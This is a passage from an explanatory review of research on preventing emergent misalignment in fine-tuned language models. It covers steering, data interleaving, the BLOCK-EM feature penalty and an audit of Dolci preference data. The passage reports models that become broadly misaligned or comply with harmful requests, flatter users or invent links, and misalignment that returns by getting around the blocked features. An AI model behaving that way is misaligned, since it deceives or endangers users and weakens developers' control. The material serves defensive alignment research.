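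The bad advice may be part of the persona itself, as with the reckless financial advice in Nadaf's experiment. If so, the evil vector already supplies it during training, so the weights don't need to learn it and it disappears when the steering is removed. The weights still have to learn to write insecure code, because the vector doesn't supply that skill.

Weaker steering works better on some datasets. On medical advice, steering with $\alpha = 1.5$ gave 1.5% broad and 49.5% narrow misalignment, compared with 1.5% and 52.4% for Interleaving++. Only 1.1% of its answers were incoherent, compared with 10.6% for Interleaving++. The results at $\alpha = 5$ therefore understate how well steering can work on this dataset. No steering strength worked on legal advice, where even $\alpha = 1$ cut narrow misalignment to 13.7% but left broad misalignment at 9.5%.

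The harmful task is only a stand-in for a legitimate skill. When the narrow task and the broad problem are both kinds of harm, a test can't show whether steering would damage a legitimate skill.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by pairing an unwanted trait with an unrelated one worth keeping. In one of its nine tests, the training data contain dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Averaged over the tests, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, ahead of concept ablation and a KL penalty. This suggests that steering has trouble with narrow tasks partly because some of them are harmful in themselves, although the loss of capital letters in Grant and colleagues' experiments shows that steering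 can also weaken a harmless trait.

The KL penalty did worst in these tests, but it differed from the one above because Riché and colleagues computed it on neutral text unrelated to the task. Their version lets the model change freely on the training prompts but resists changes elsewhere, so it also keeps the model from using French outside those prompts.

The inoculation adapter is a stronger relative of preventative steering. This method trains a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone, keeps it attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards the first. It suppressed unwanted traits more than steering did but preserved less of the wanted ones. A version with trainable gates, which can reduce the frozen adapter's effect, preserved wanted traits about as well as steering and still suppressed unwanted ones more. The confidence intervals are wide,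 so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Benign tasks

Kaczér and colleagues tested benign learning on three tasks. OpSwap is a synthetic set of arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. In its first altered tier, "+" and "×" swap meanings, so $(4 + 2) \times (4 \div 2) - 2$ equals 8. FoQA asks questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, which they used for reinforcement learning.

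Steering did not lower scores on the two supervised tasks. On the altered tiers of OpSwap, steered models scored 32–39% and ordinarily fine-tuned models 30–38%, while models trained with the KL penalty scored 0–1%, no better than before training. The original model gives the new answers very low probability, and a KL penalty computed on the training data discourages the model from raising it. The penalty does not hurt performance on every unfamiliar task, since on Faroese it slightly improved the score, from 41.6% to 44.6%.

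Steering improved the Faroese score even more, to an average of 48.9% over five runs, compared with 40.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may reduce overfitting but don't know why it helps. In the simple example, benign data require no evil, so steering would push the weights somewhat below zero. Evidently that doesn't interfere with arithmetic or reading Faroese.

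Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that ordinary benchmarks can miss other side effects. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach hallucination, while steering the models towards hallucination. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the steering strengths. But for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, even though its hallucination rate was still 77.3%.

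That side effect is welcome. Training on hallucinations seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the HarmBench success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%, but the model's score on another safety test improved. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so these smaller changes could be noise.

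### Why steering failed under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model gets problems without example answers. It writes its own attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 maths problems with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at each problem (here, four). They tested every model on 100 other problems, with steering turned off during the test, and averaged the results over three seeds.

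| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 90.7% |
| GRPO with steering, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.0% |
| GRPO with steering, $\alpha = 5$ | 38.3% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 87.7% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| GRPO with 5% random interleaving | 91.3% |

This is probably because reinforcement learning depends on what the steered model can already do. In supervised training, the dataset supplies the right answer even if the steered model was unlikely to write it, but under GRPO the model has to produce a right answer before training can reinforce it. During training, the steered models answered correctly 0.0% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 10.7% at $\alpha = 5$, compared with 92.9% without steering. If all four attempts at a problem are wrong, comparing them can't teach the model to solve it. The reward also included format, so training could still change the weights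 without improving the maths.

This explanation fits the result at $\alpha = 1$, which left the model where it started. It doesn't fully explain why $\alpha = 5$ left the model much worse than before training, although its attempts were right slightly more often. The outcome also varied a lot between seeds. Measuring the steered model's accuracy before any training would show whether the vector itself prevents right answers or training causes the failure. The evil prompt didn't cause this damage, so the damage seems to come from shifting the activations rather than from asking for an evil character.

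This is one small experiment with one vector on a benign task. It shows that a developer can't safely leave steering on for every customer, but it doesn't test whether steering could prevent misalignment that reinforcement learning causes.

### Why selected data came out ahead

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that Interleaving++ is the best remedy overall. It trains the model to stay aligned on ordinary questions and leaves the harmful examples unchanged, so the model can still learn the narrow task from them. Steering and the KL penalty act on the harmful examples, where the narrow task and the broad persona are hard to separate. The researchers tested interleaving with selected data on OpSwap and Faroese, where it did no harm. For maths, they report results only for random interleaving.

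Selection mattered most on the 7B model. Random interleaving made that model less coherent as more data was added. At 50% extra data, 26.4% of its answers were incoherent, compared with 13.4% for Interleaving++. Interleaving++ also cut the broad misalignment caused by insecure code from 4.0% to 0.3%, even though the three misaligned models used to select the examples had been trained only on medical, legal and security advice.

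The evidence for selection is weaker on the 32B model. With 5% extra data, Interleaving++ hardly beat random interleaving (4.5% against 5.2% broad misalignment), and without the refusal filter, selection did worse than random, at 11.3%. With 50% extra data, Interleaving++ reduced misalignment to 0.3% and on-policy interleaving reduced it to 0.5%, but 9.0% of the Interleaving++ model's answers were incoherent, compared with 0.04% for on-policy. For the larger model, using answers written by the original model looks at least as good as selecting them.

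On-policy interleaving is also simpler, because selection needs deliberately misaligned models. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with three such models takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs. At the same rate per run, training the three models would add about 2.4 GPU-hours. This is little compute, but the developer needs examples that reliably produce the kind of misalignment in question. The score uses only output probabilities, so selection doesn't require examining the models' internals.

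Interleaving has a weakness that general questions may not reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt instructed it to write its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. The benign examples apparently taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation, but not in settings that resembled the harmful data. Kaczér and colleagues report no separate results for general questions with such cues, so the low rates for interleaving may partly reflect the prompts they tested.

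## BLOCK-EM: penalizing growth in selected features

BLOCK-EM fine-tunes a model while penalizing the growth of a few features that cause misalignment and the weakening of features that protect against it. Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu of Carnegie Mellon University introduced the method in *BLOCK-EM*, a 2026 conference paper. When preventative steering and CAFT prevent misalignment, they often also keep the model from learning its narrow task. BLOCK-EM constrains only about 20 features and leaves the model free to change in every other way. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it prevented most emergent misalignment and the model still learned the narrow task nearly as well, but the misalignment came back when training continued.

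### Persona features in GPT-4o

The method builds on Wang and colleagues' finding that a few SAE features control emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained their SAE on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the concepts that shape generalization to form during pre-training. The strongest of the ten features they found, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of satirically bad advice.

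Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones, and that strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to lower the loss on bad advice. Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation.

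The feature's activity also gave an early warning, rising substantially when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues caution that this was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had prompts that brought it out.

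OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) looks at the features whose activity fell most during training on bad advice. Many of these relate to answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. However, subtracting many of the features that best realigned models from the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. These features seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the persona features drive it.

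In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They read descriptions of the features that had shifted most and chose about 30 per model. About a fifth of these made an aligned model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature that responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice.

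As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 random features each, taken from the same group of strongly shifted features. At the best strength that kept answers coherent, steering with the random features produced an average of 0.06% to 0.20% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. This is a fairly demanding control, because fine-tuning had changed the random features a lot too.

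Two of their other findings matter when choosing features to block. The size of a feature's shift did not predict how much misalignment the feature caused when steered. The amount of misalignment a feature could cause also did not predict how much it could remove. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, the features that caused the most misalignment failed to realign the fine-tuned models across domains.

### Testing features in both directions

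Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore test whether each candidate can both cause misalignment and remove it. They start with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and a copy they made misaligned by fine-tuning it on incorrect financial advice. Their SAE has about 131,000 features and reads the output of layer 20 of 32.

They run both versions on 44 prompts taken from Wang and colleagues and compute how much the average activity of each feature $k$ changed:

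$$\Delta_k = \bar z_k^{\text{mis}} - \bar z_k^{\text{orig}}.$$

The 250 features with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases become candidates.

BLOCK-EM then steers with each candidate feature at a fixed strength. If the feature's activity rose during fine-tuning, BLOCK-EM adds its direction to the original model and counts how many answers become misaligned (induction). It also subtracts the direction from the misaligned copy and counts how many fewer answers are misaligned (repair). If the feature's activity fell, it reverses the signs. It then adds the two effects and keeps the 40 features with the highest totals among those that rose and the 40 with the highest among those that fell.

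For each remaining feature, they then try a range of strengths and use the largest that stays within the 10% limit on incoherent answers that Wang and colleagues had used. If $M(\alpha)$ is the percentage of misaligned answers at steering strength $\alpha$, the final score is

$$s_k = \big[M_{\text{orig}}(\alpha_{\text{ind}}) - M_{\text{orig}}(0)\big] + \big[M_{\text{mis}}(0) - M_{\text{mis}}(\alpha_{\text{rep}})\big].$$

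Suppose steering raises misalignment in the original model from 0% to 30% and lowers it in the misaligned copy from 40% to 15%. The score is 30 + 25 = 55 points. The 20 features with the highest scores make up the blocked set. For their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a slight variant that required both effects to be above zero and then ranked features only by how much steering lowered misalignment in the misaligned copy. They saw no meaningful difference between the two rules.

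This procedure takes a lot of computation. Steering 500 candidates in both models on 44 prompts requires generating 44,000 answers, even with one answer per prompt, and the search over strengths adds roughly 100,000 more. The developer also has to train a misaligned model first, and needs prompts and a judge that can detect the misalignment. BLOCK-EM can therefore prevent a problem the developer has already produced, but it can't find unknown ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their feature sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so users of that model can skip the search.

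BLOCK-EM chooses among SAE features by their effect on behaviour, so unlike SHIFT and CAFT, it doesn't require anyone to interpret them. Its use of SAE features without that step makes it a borderline case of interpretability under Samuel Marks's definition.

The first step may also discard useful features, since a feature can cause misalignment without being among those that changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tested an alternative that resembles the first step of SHIFT. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each containing one aligned and one misaligned answer from the same model to the same prompt. They then used gradients to estimate how much more each feature contributed to the misaligned answer than to the aligned one. The top 100 features by this measure included more that could steer the model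 towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity. This method can shortlist features without a second, closely related model, but the developer still needs a model that sometimes misbehaves.

### A penalty that works in one direction

During fine-tuning, BLOCK-EM runs the current model and a frozen copy of the original on the same training text. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the current model and $z_k^0$ its activity in the original. If $K^+$ contains the blocked features that rise with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fall, the penalty at each token of the response is

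$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2.$$

Ustaomeroglu and Qu average this over the response tokens to get $\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$, and train on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}.$$

If a feature in $K^+$ has an activity of 0.5 in the original model and 2.0 in the tuned model, its term is $(2.0 - 0.5)^2 = 2.25$. If its activity in the tuned model is 0.3 instead, the difference is negative, so the term is zero. For a feature in $K^-$ that also starts at 0.5, a drop to 0.3 gives a term of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and a rise to 2.0 gives zero.

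Because the increase is squared, the penalty has little effect on a very small increase but a stronger effect as the feature grows. The values of $\lambda$ are large enough that even small increases add substantially to the loss. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, a single feature that is 0.01 above its original level on every token adds 1.3.

BLOCK-EM lets the model keep as much of a concept as the original model had on the same text, whereas CAFT removes the concept from the activations entirely during training. BLOCK-EM is also much narrower than the penalty on feature distance that Kaczér and colleagues tested, which applied to every change in the activations it covered. After training, the model runs without the SAE or the frozen copy.

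### Results across domains

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, usually making one pass through 5,900 examples of bad advice or vulnerable code. They measured broad misalignment on 29 prompts they had not used to select features. They used two other language models to judge the answers, counting sarcastic or absurd ones as incoherent rather than misaligned. They measured in-domain performance by how often the model gave the bad advice or wrote the vulnerable code it had been trained to produce.

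Ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice raised misalignment from 0% to 40%. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, misalignment reached only 21%, with negligible incoherence and about the same in-domain performance. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, misalignment was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

Freezing layers 21 to 32 gave a better trade-off. The penalty acts on the output of layer 20, so its gradient can't reach the later layers. Those layers can normally adapt in ways that weaken the penalty's effect. With them frozen, BLOCK-EM cut misalignment from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed close to its level under ordinary fine-tuning.

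They then trained on six other domains (health, law, careers, education, car maintenance and code vulnerabilities) while penalizing growth in the 20 features found with financial advice. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment by 93% on average. A reduction of that size would take a model from 40% misaligned answers to about 3%. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and in-domain performance fell by 4.14% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Features found with health advice also reduced misalignment from training on financial advice. Misalignment again fell substantially when they repeated the procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, finding new features for each model.

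The 4.14% figure is an average of relative changes, so a large gain in one domain could hide losses in others. Such gains may occur, because *BLOCK-EM* reports that a variant with 42 blocked features improved in-domain performance, but it gives conflicting figures for the size of the improvement. At the same penalty strength of 10,000, one passage gives a 97% reduction in misalignment and a 40.37% gain in in-domain performance, while a figure caption gives 95.10% and 24.65%. This variant was also one of 15 feature sets tested, so the result for the original 20 features is safer to rely on.

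The transfer between domains is encouraging because a developer might need only one misaligned model for each base model. But the domains are fairly similar. Five of the six involve advice, and the data derive from Wang and colleagues, who suggested that their advice datasets produced similar misalignment because they were all generated in the same way.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a misalignment direction that failed badly when transferred to another model. The direction came from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code. Ablating it from a version trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment, although ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it. The paper also reports that changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment even when the content stayed the same. The transfer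 experiment ablated a single direction and did not use BLOCK-EM, whose finance features did work on code vulnerabilities. Still, a developer with a new kind of training data should check that features found elsewhere help.

### Checking that the chosen features matter

Penalizing 20 randomly chosen features did not reduce misalignment, but as with SHIFT, this is a weak control. A more informative comparison used the 20 features whose activity had changed most, chosen without testing their effects. Penalizing these reduced misalignment only partly, so the induction and repair tests improve the selection.

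The most convincing control kept the same 20 features but shuffled which ones the penalty stopped from rising and which it stopped from falling. This made BLOCK-EM much less effective, so the benefit depends on opposing the particular changes that accompany misalignment, not just on restricting influential features. Blocking only the increases or only the decreases also worked less well than blocking both, which fits OpenAI's finding that training on bad advice weakens protective features as well as strengthening harmful ones.

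Ustaomeroglu and Qu also varied the number of blocked features from 1 to 20, and misalignment dropped sharply at around 13. The three features added between 10 and 13 had little effect when blocked on their own, so the drop depended on blocking enough features together. Larger sets generally reduced misalignment further but tended to weaken performance on the narrow task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could make training unstable.

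### Comparison with other remedies

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other methods on the same six domains: inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty, and steering the fine-tuned model away from misalignment at test time. For test-time steering, they tried directions from both an SAE and a linear probe and reported the better result. They varied the strength of each method and plotted how much it reduced misalignment against how much it changed in-domain performance. At similar levels of in-domain performance, BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than the other methods.

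When the two methods reduced misalignment by similar amounts, the KL penalty usually lowered in-domain performance more than BLOCK-EM did. As in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, this happened because the KL penalty directly opposes learning the bad advice. BLOCK-EM lets the model learn that advice as long as doing so doesn't strengthen the blocked persona features or weaken the protective ones.

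None of the four methods compared with BLOCK-EM adds ordinary examples to the training data, the remedy that Kaczér and colleagues found best overall. BLOCK-EM did better than several other ways of training on an unchanged set of examples, but the comparison doesn't show that a developer who can add data should prefer it.

The test prompts were also unrelated to the training domains. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can persist on prompts that resemble the harmful data, even after training on mixed data or after later fine-tuning on benign data, a remedy that had worked for Wang and colleagues. BLOCK-EM might do better on such prompts because its penalty applies directly to the harmful examples, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not report testing this.

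### Why misalignment returns with longer training

All the results so far come from a single pass through the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. Yet the penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model became misaligned without moving the blocked features much in the penalized directions.

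They considered three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- The meaning of the SAE features changed during training, so the penalty no longer applied to the right concepts.
- Layers 1 to 20 learned to represent misalignment at layer 20 along directions outside the blocked set.
- Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty can't reach, learned to produce misaligned answers from the constrained activations.

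BLOCK-EM argues that a change in the features' meaning is unlikely to be the main cause, because the SAE still reconstructed the layer 20 activations well after longer training. This is limited evidence, since an SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately even if later layers have begun to use some of its features differently.

To test the role of the later layers, BLOCK-EM froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the longer training. Misalignment still returned, so it doesn't require changes in those layers, though such changes could contribute when the layers aren't frozen.

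Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. They patched the model that had become misaligned despite the penalty, replacing its layer 20 activation with the original model's as it generated each new token. Layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. The later layers therefore couldn't produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or earlier.

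In another patching experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced only the activations for the prompt and then let the model write its answer normally. This reduced misalignment more at layers before 20 than at layer 20 or later. The result also suggests that the earlier layers set up the misaligned behaviour, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider it weak evidence because they did not patch the generated tokens.

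Patching replaced the whole activation, so it couldn't identify which directions carried the signal. To find them, BLOCK-EM repeated the feature search, comparing the misaligned model with the original. This search found 20 promising features at layer 20, with an average induction-and-repair score of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original blocked set. Training again with an expanded set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment consistently lower over several passes. This supports the idea that the model had found a way around the original features. But the expanded set was five times as large, and blocking more features usually helps, so a set of 100 features from the first search alone would have been a better comparison.

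The model had plenty of room to find another route to misalignment, because the activations at layer 20 have 4,096 dimensions and BLOCK-EM constrained 20 features. The penalty discourages certain ways of becoming misaligned, but it doesn't remove the reason misalignment lowers the training loss. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone with the help of a KL penalty, but that general misalignment achieves a lower loss. If the same is true here, continued training will keep favouring any unblocked route to general misalignment.

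Nadaf's projection of persona directions, which acted at three layers instead of one, still worked after a second pass through the data. But it eliminated performance on the narrow task, which BLOCK-EM mostly preserved after one pass. The two studies used different models and training data, so we can't tell from them whether lasting protection requires losing the narrow task.

To find more features to block, a developer has to train another misaligned model and repeat the search, and the next set may still be incomplete. The developer could instead stop training earlier. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that became misaligned after training on insecure code had completed an average of 93% of their learning on the narrow task before the misalignment appeared.

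## Correcting preference training on the Dolci dataset

The experiments on emergent misalignment used a few thousand examples that all taught the same fault, which the researchers knew in advance. Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, uses hundreds of thousands of examples meant to teach many things, and nobody reads them all. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find and correct unintended lessons in this kind of data. Their audit of the data predicted much of what training would change, including behaviours that few people would think to test for. Their corrections worked well on broad behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, but had little effect on narrow ones.

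### The data and the training method

Dolci is the open dataset behind Olmo 3, a family of language models from the research institute Ai2. Its preference portion contains 259,922 pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the pairs come from heuristics, a GPT model acting as judge, and synthetic multi-turn conversations. Ai2's researchers knew that preference data often reward long-winded answers and took steps to counter this. The audit looks for spurious cues other than length.

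A model first learns from example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a pair $d$ with prompt $x$, let $\pi_\theta$ give the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of the SFT model. The ratio $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_0(y \mid x)$ is then the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response $y$. With $y^+$ as the chosen response and $y^-$ as the rejected one, define

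$$\Delta_\theta(d) = \log\rho(y^+) - \log\rho(y^-).$$ DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta(d))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The label doesn't record why one response is better. If chosen responses tend to contain more bold text, writing more bold text is one way to lower the loss.

Ai2 (2026) publishes the preference pairs, the training recipes and the intermediate models. Bhalla and colleagues could therefore compare a model before and after DPO, trace a change to particular pairs, and retrain with those pairs altered.

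### Auditing the preferences

The audit starts with an SAE of about 65,000 features, trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on Dolci. Because SAEs of this size tend to split a concept across several features, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that are often active on the same texts into 814 clusters.

Their global view shows where in the dataset the labels favour or disfavour each feature cluster. For pair $i$ and feature $g$, $b_{i,g}$ is +1 if the feature is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score on that pair is the average of $b_{i,g}$ over its features. For example, if four of a cluster's ten features pass the threshold only in the chosen response and one passes it only in the rejected response, the score is 0.3.

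They also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by subject, using the features active in either response and ignoring which response was chosen. Two pairs about violent content go in the same group even if the chosen response refuses in one and complies in the other. Grouping pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have made a later test for such differences circular. For each group, the test subtracts a cluster's average score on the other pairs from its average score inside the group. This removes differences common to the whole dataset, such as those caused by longer chosen responses, which would push many features over the threshold in every group.

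The 814 clusters and 512 groups give more than 400,000 combinations to rank. Bhalla and colleagues keep only those where the difference has the same sign in two halves of the data. A difference due to noise alone would pass that check half the time, so they also rank combinations by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, which favours differences that are large in both. GPT-5-mini writes a short description of each cluster, and a person browses the results.

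The second, prompt-specific view groups features that appear together in prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly, and tests whether the chosen responses in those pairs differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. This matters for behaviors like refusal, because a higher overall rate of refusals in chosen responses could teach the model to refuse only dangerous requests or to refuse harmless ones too.

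### What the audit predicted

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. The global predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between clusters ($R^2 = 0.9$). The prompt-specific predictions were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). Many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect on the model is small and hard to measure.

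Some agreement is expected, since DPO directly raises the probability of chosen responses. The check also used prompts from the training data and the same SAE that made the predictions, so it doesn't show that 90% of behavioural change on new prompts is predictable. The SAE explains 83% of the variance in activations on the Dolci pairs, so the audit can't detect concepts in the remaining 17%.

The more useful result is a list of specific problems in the data. The global view found many pairs in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction, and the rejected response refuses. Standard safety tests then confirmed that DPO made the model comply with harmful requests more often. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, an independent study, found the same pattern in Olmo-3-7B, which became safer during SFT and less safe during DPO.

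The prompt-specific view turned up four narrower behaviours:

- The model learns to praise people who ask confused physics questions.
- It adds links when someone asks for resources on a sensitive subject, and most of the links don't exist.
- It gets better at recognizing which benchmark a question comes from.
- It writes a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

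The fan fiction is good evidence that an audit of internal features can expose a cue nobody suspected. The SHIFT experiments on gender couldn't test this. An earlier project at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Bhalla and colleagues did this work, had to start from a known harmful behaviour in OLMo 2. The researchers ranked the DPO pairs by their connection to that behaviour, then retrained the model after either removing the top 30,000 pairs or swapping their labels.

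It is less clear whether the audit needs the model's internals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what another model will learn, whereas features measure it directly. Goodfire offers no experiment to support this and sells a product built on the technique. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compared activations with text embeddings, which represent a text's meaning without using the model being trained. Activations predicted changes in a model's values better for DPO, and embeddings did better for SFT. Many of the values rose and fell with the model's general willingness to refuse, so a method could do fairly well by predicting only that willingness. The study describes its overall results as somewhat inconclusive.

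### The idea of explaining away

A developer who finds an unwanted concept in the audit can then intervene in the data, the prompt, the activations or the reward. Bhalla and colleagues treat these as four versions of one idea, "explaining away".

They start from a standard result about preference training. Suppose a developer maximizes a reward $r(x,y)$ while a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point $\pi_0$. The best possible model is then

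$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Training multiplies each response's original probability, up to normalization, by a factor that increases with its reward. Suppose the reward is a sum over concepts, $r = \sum_i \log c_i(x,y)$, where $c_i$ measures how well a response expresses concept $i$. Each concept then multiplies this factor by $c_i^{1/\beta}$. If an unwanted concept $u$ happens to correlate with the preferred responses, the aim is for something other than the model's weights to account for $c_u^{1/\beta}$.

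Data filtering removes the examples or tokens in which $u$ predicts the label, so the factor never enters the reward. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering supply $u$ from outside during training, whereas CAFT removes it. Supplying the concept makes the unwanted responses more likely from the outset, by an amount

$$A_u(x,y) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x, u) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x),$$

where the first term is the log-probability with the prompt or steering in place. If a request for goblins makes a goblin-filled answer ten times as likely, training no longer has to supply that factor of ten, and the effect disappears along with the request.

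The fourth option, reward shaping, subtracts a score for the concept directly:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y).$$

The score $s_u$ can be the strength of an SAE feature, the projection of an activation onto a direction, or the output of a probe. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2.0 and a score of 0.8 for heavy formatting, while a plainer answer has a reward of 1.5 and a score of 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards become $2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2$ and $1.5 - 0.1 = 1.4$, so the plainer answer now has the higher reward. With $\beta = 1$, the tilt originally multiplied the probability of the formatted answer relative to the plainer one by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and after the correction it multiplies it by $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$.

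The preference flips once $\lambda$ passes about 0.71. Whether it should flip depends on how much of the original half-point advantage came from formatting, which the data don't show. If the first answer was also more accurate, a large $\lambda$ would penalize it too heavily. A developer therefore has to choose $\lambda$ based on its results.

DPO has no separate reward to edit, so Bhalla and colleagues put the correction inside the loss:

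$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta(d) + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\big),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The pull of a pair on the model is proportional to one minus the value of $\sigma$. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta = 0$, so every pair ordinarily has a pull of 0.5. If the chosen response expresses the unwanted concept more, and the added term is 2, the pull drops to 0.12. If the rejected response expresses it more and the term is −2, the pull rises to 0.88. A single pair still pulls towards its chosen response, but across many pairs the balance can reverse. A negative $\lambda$ does the opposite and strengthens a concept the developer wants.

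### Planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested all four interventions on faults they had introduced deliberately. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 13,680 preference pairs, about 5% of the total, in which the chosen response showed a trait and the rejected one was neutral. The traits included forced cheerfulness, overconfidence, bureaucratic formality and mentioning goblins. The researchers also rewrote some of the SFT answers, because if a model almost never shows a trait, DPO can hardly teach it without damaging the model's other abilities. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions.

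All four interventions could substantially reduce the planted traits. Token filtering, which removes individual words, was less reliable for a diffuse trait such as formality, because it doesn't depend on a small set of words. Goodfire reports that the audit also detected the planted goblins.

This test was favourable because the researchers knew each trait and could compute its direction from separate examples that GPT-4.1-mini had written to show it. On new examples from the same model, these directions distinguished examples with the trait from those without it almost perfectly. The researchers could also write inoculation prompts that described exactly what they had planted, whereas real preference data come without such a description.

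### Formatting habits

DPO on Dolci makes Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. A string search can count these, so the experiment needed no judge model. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one element at a time and measured the rates of all five, on a scale where 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before it.

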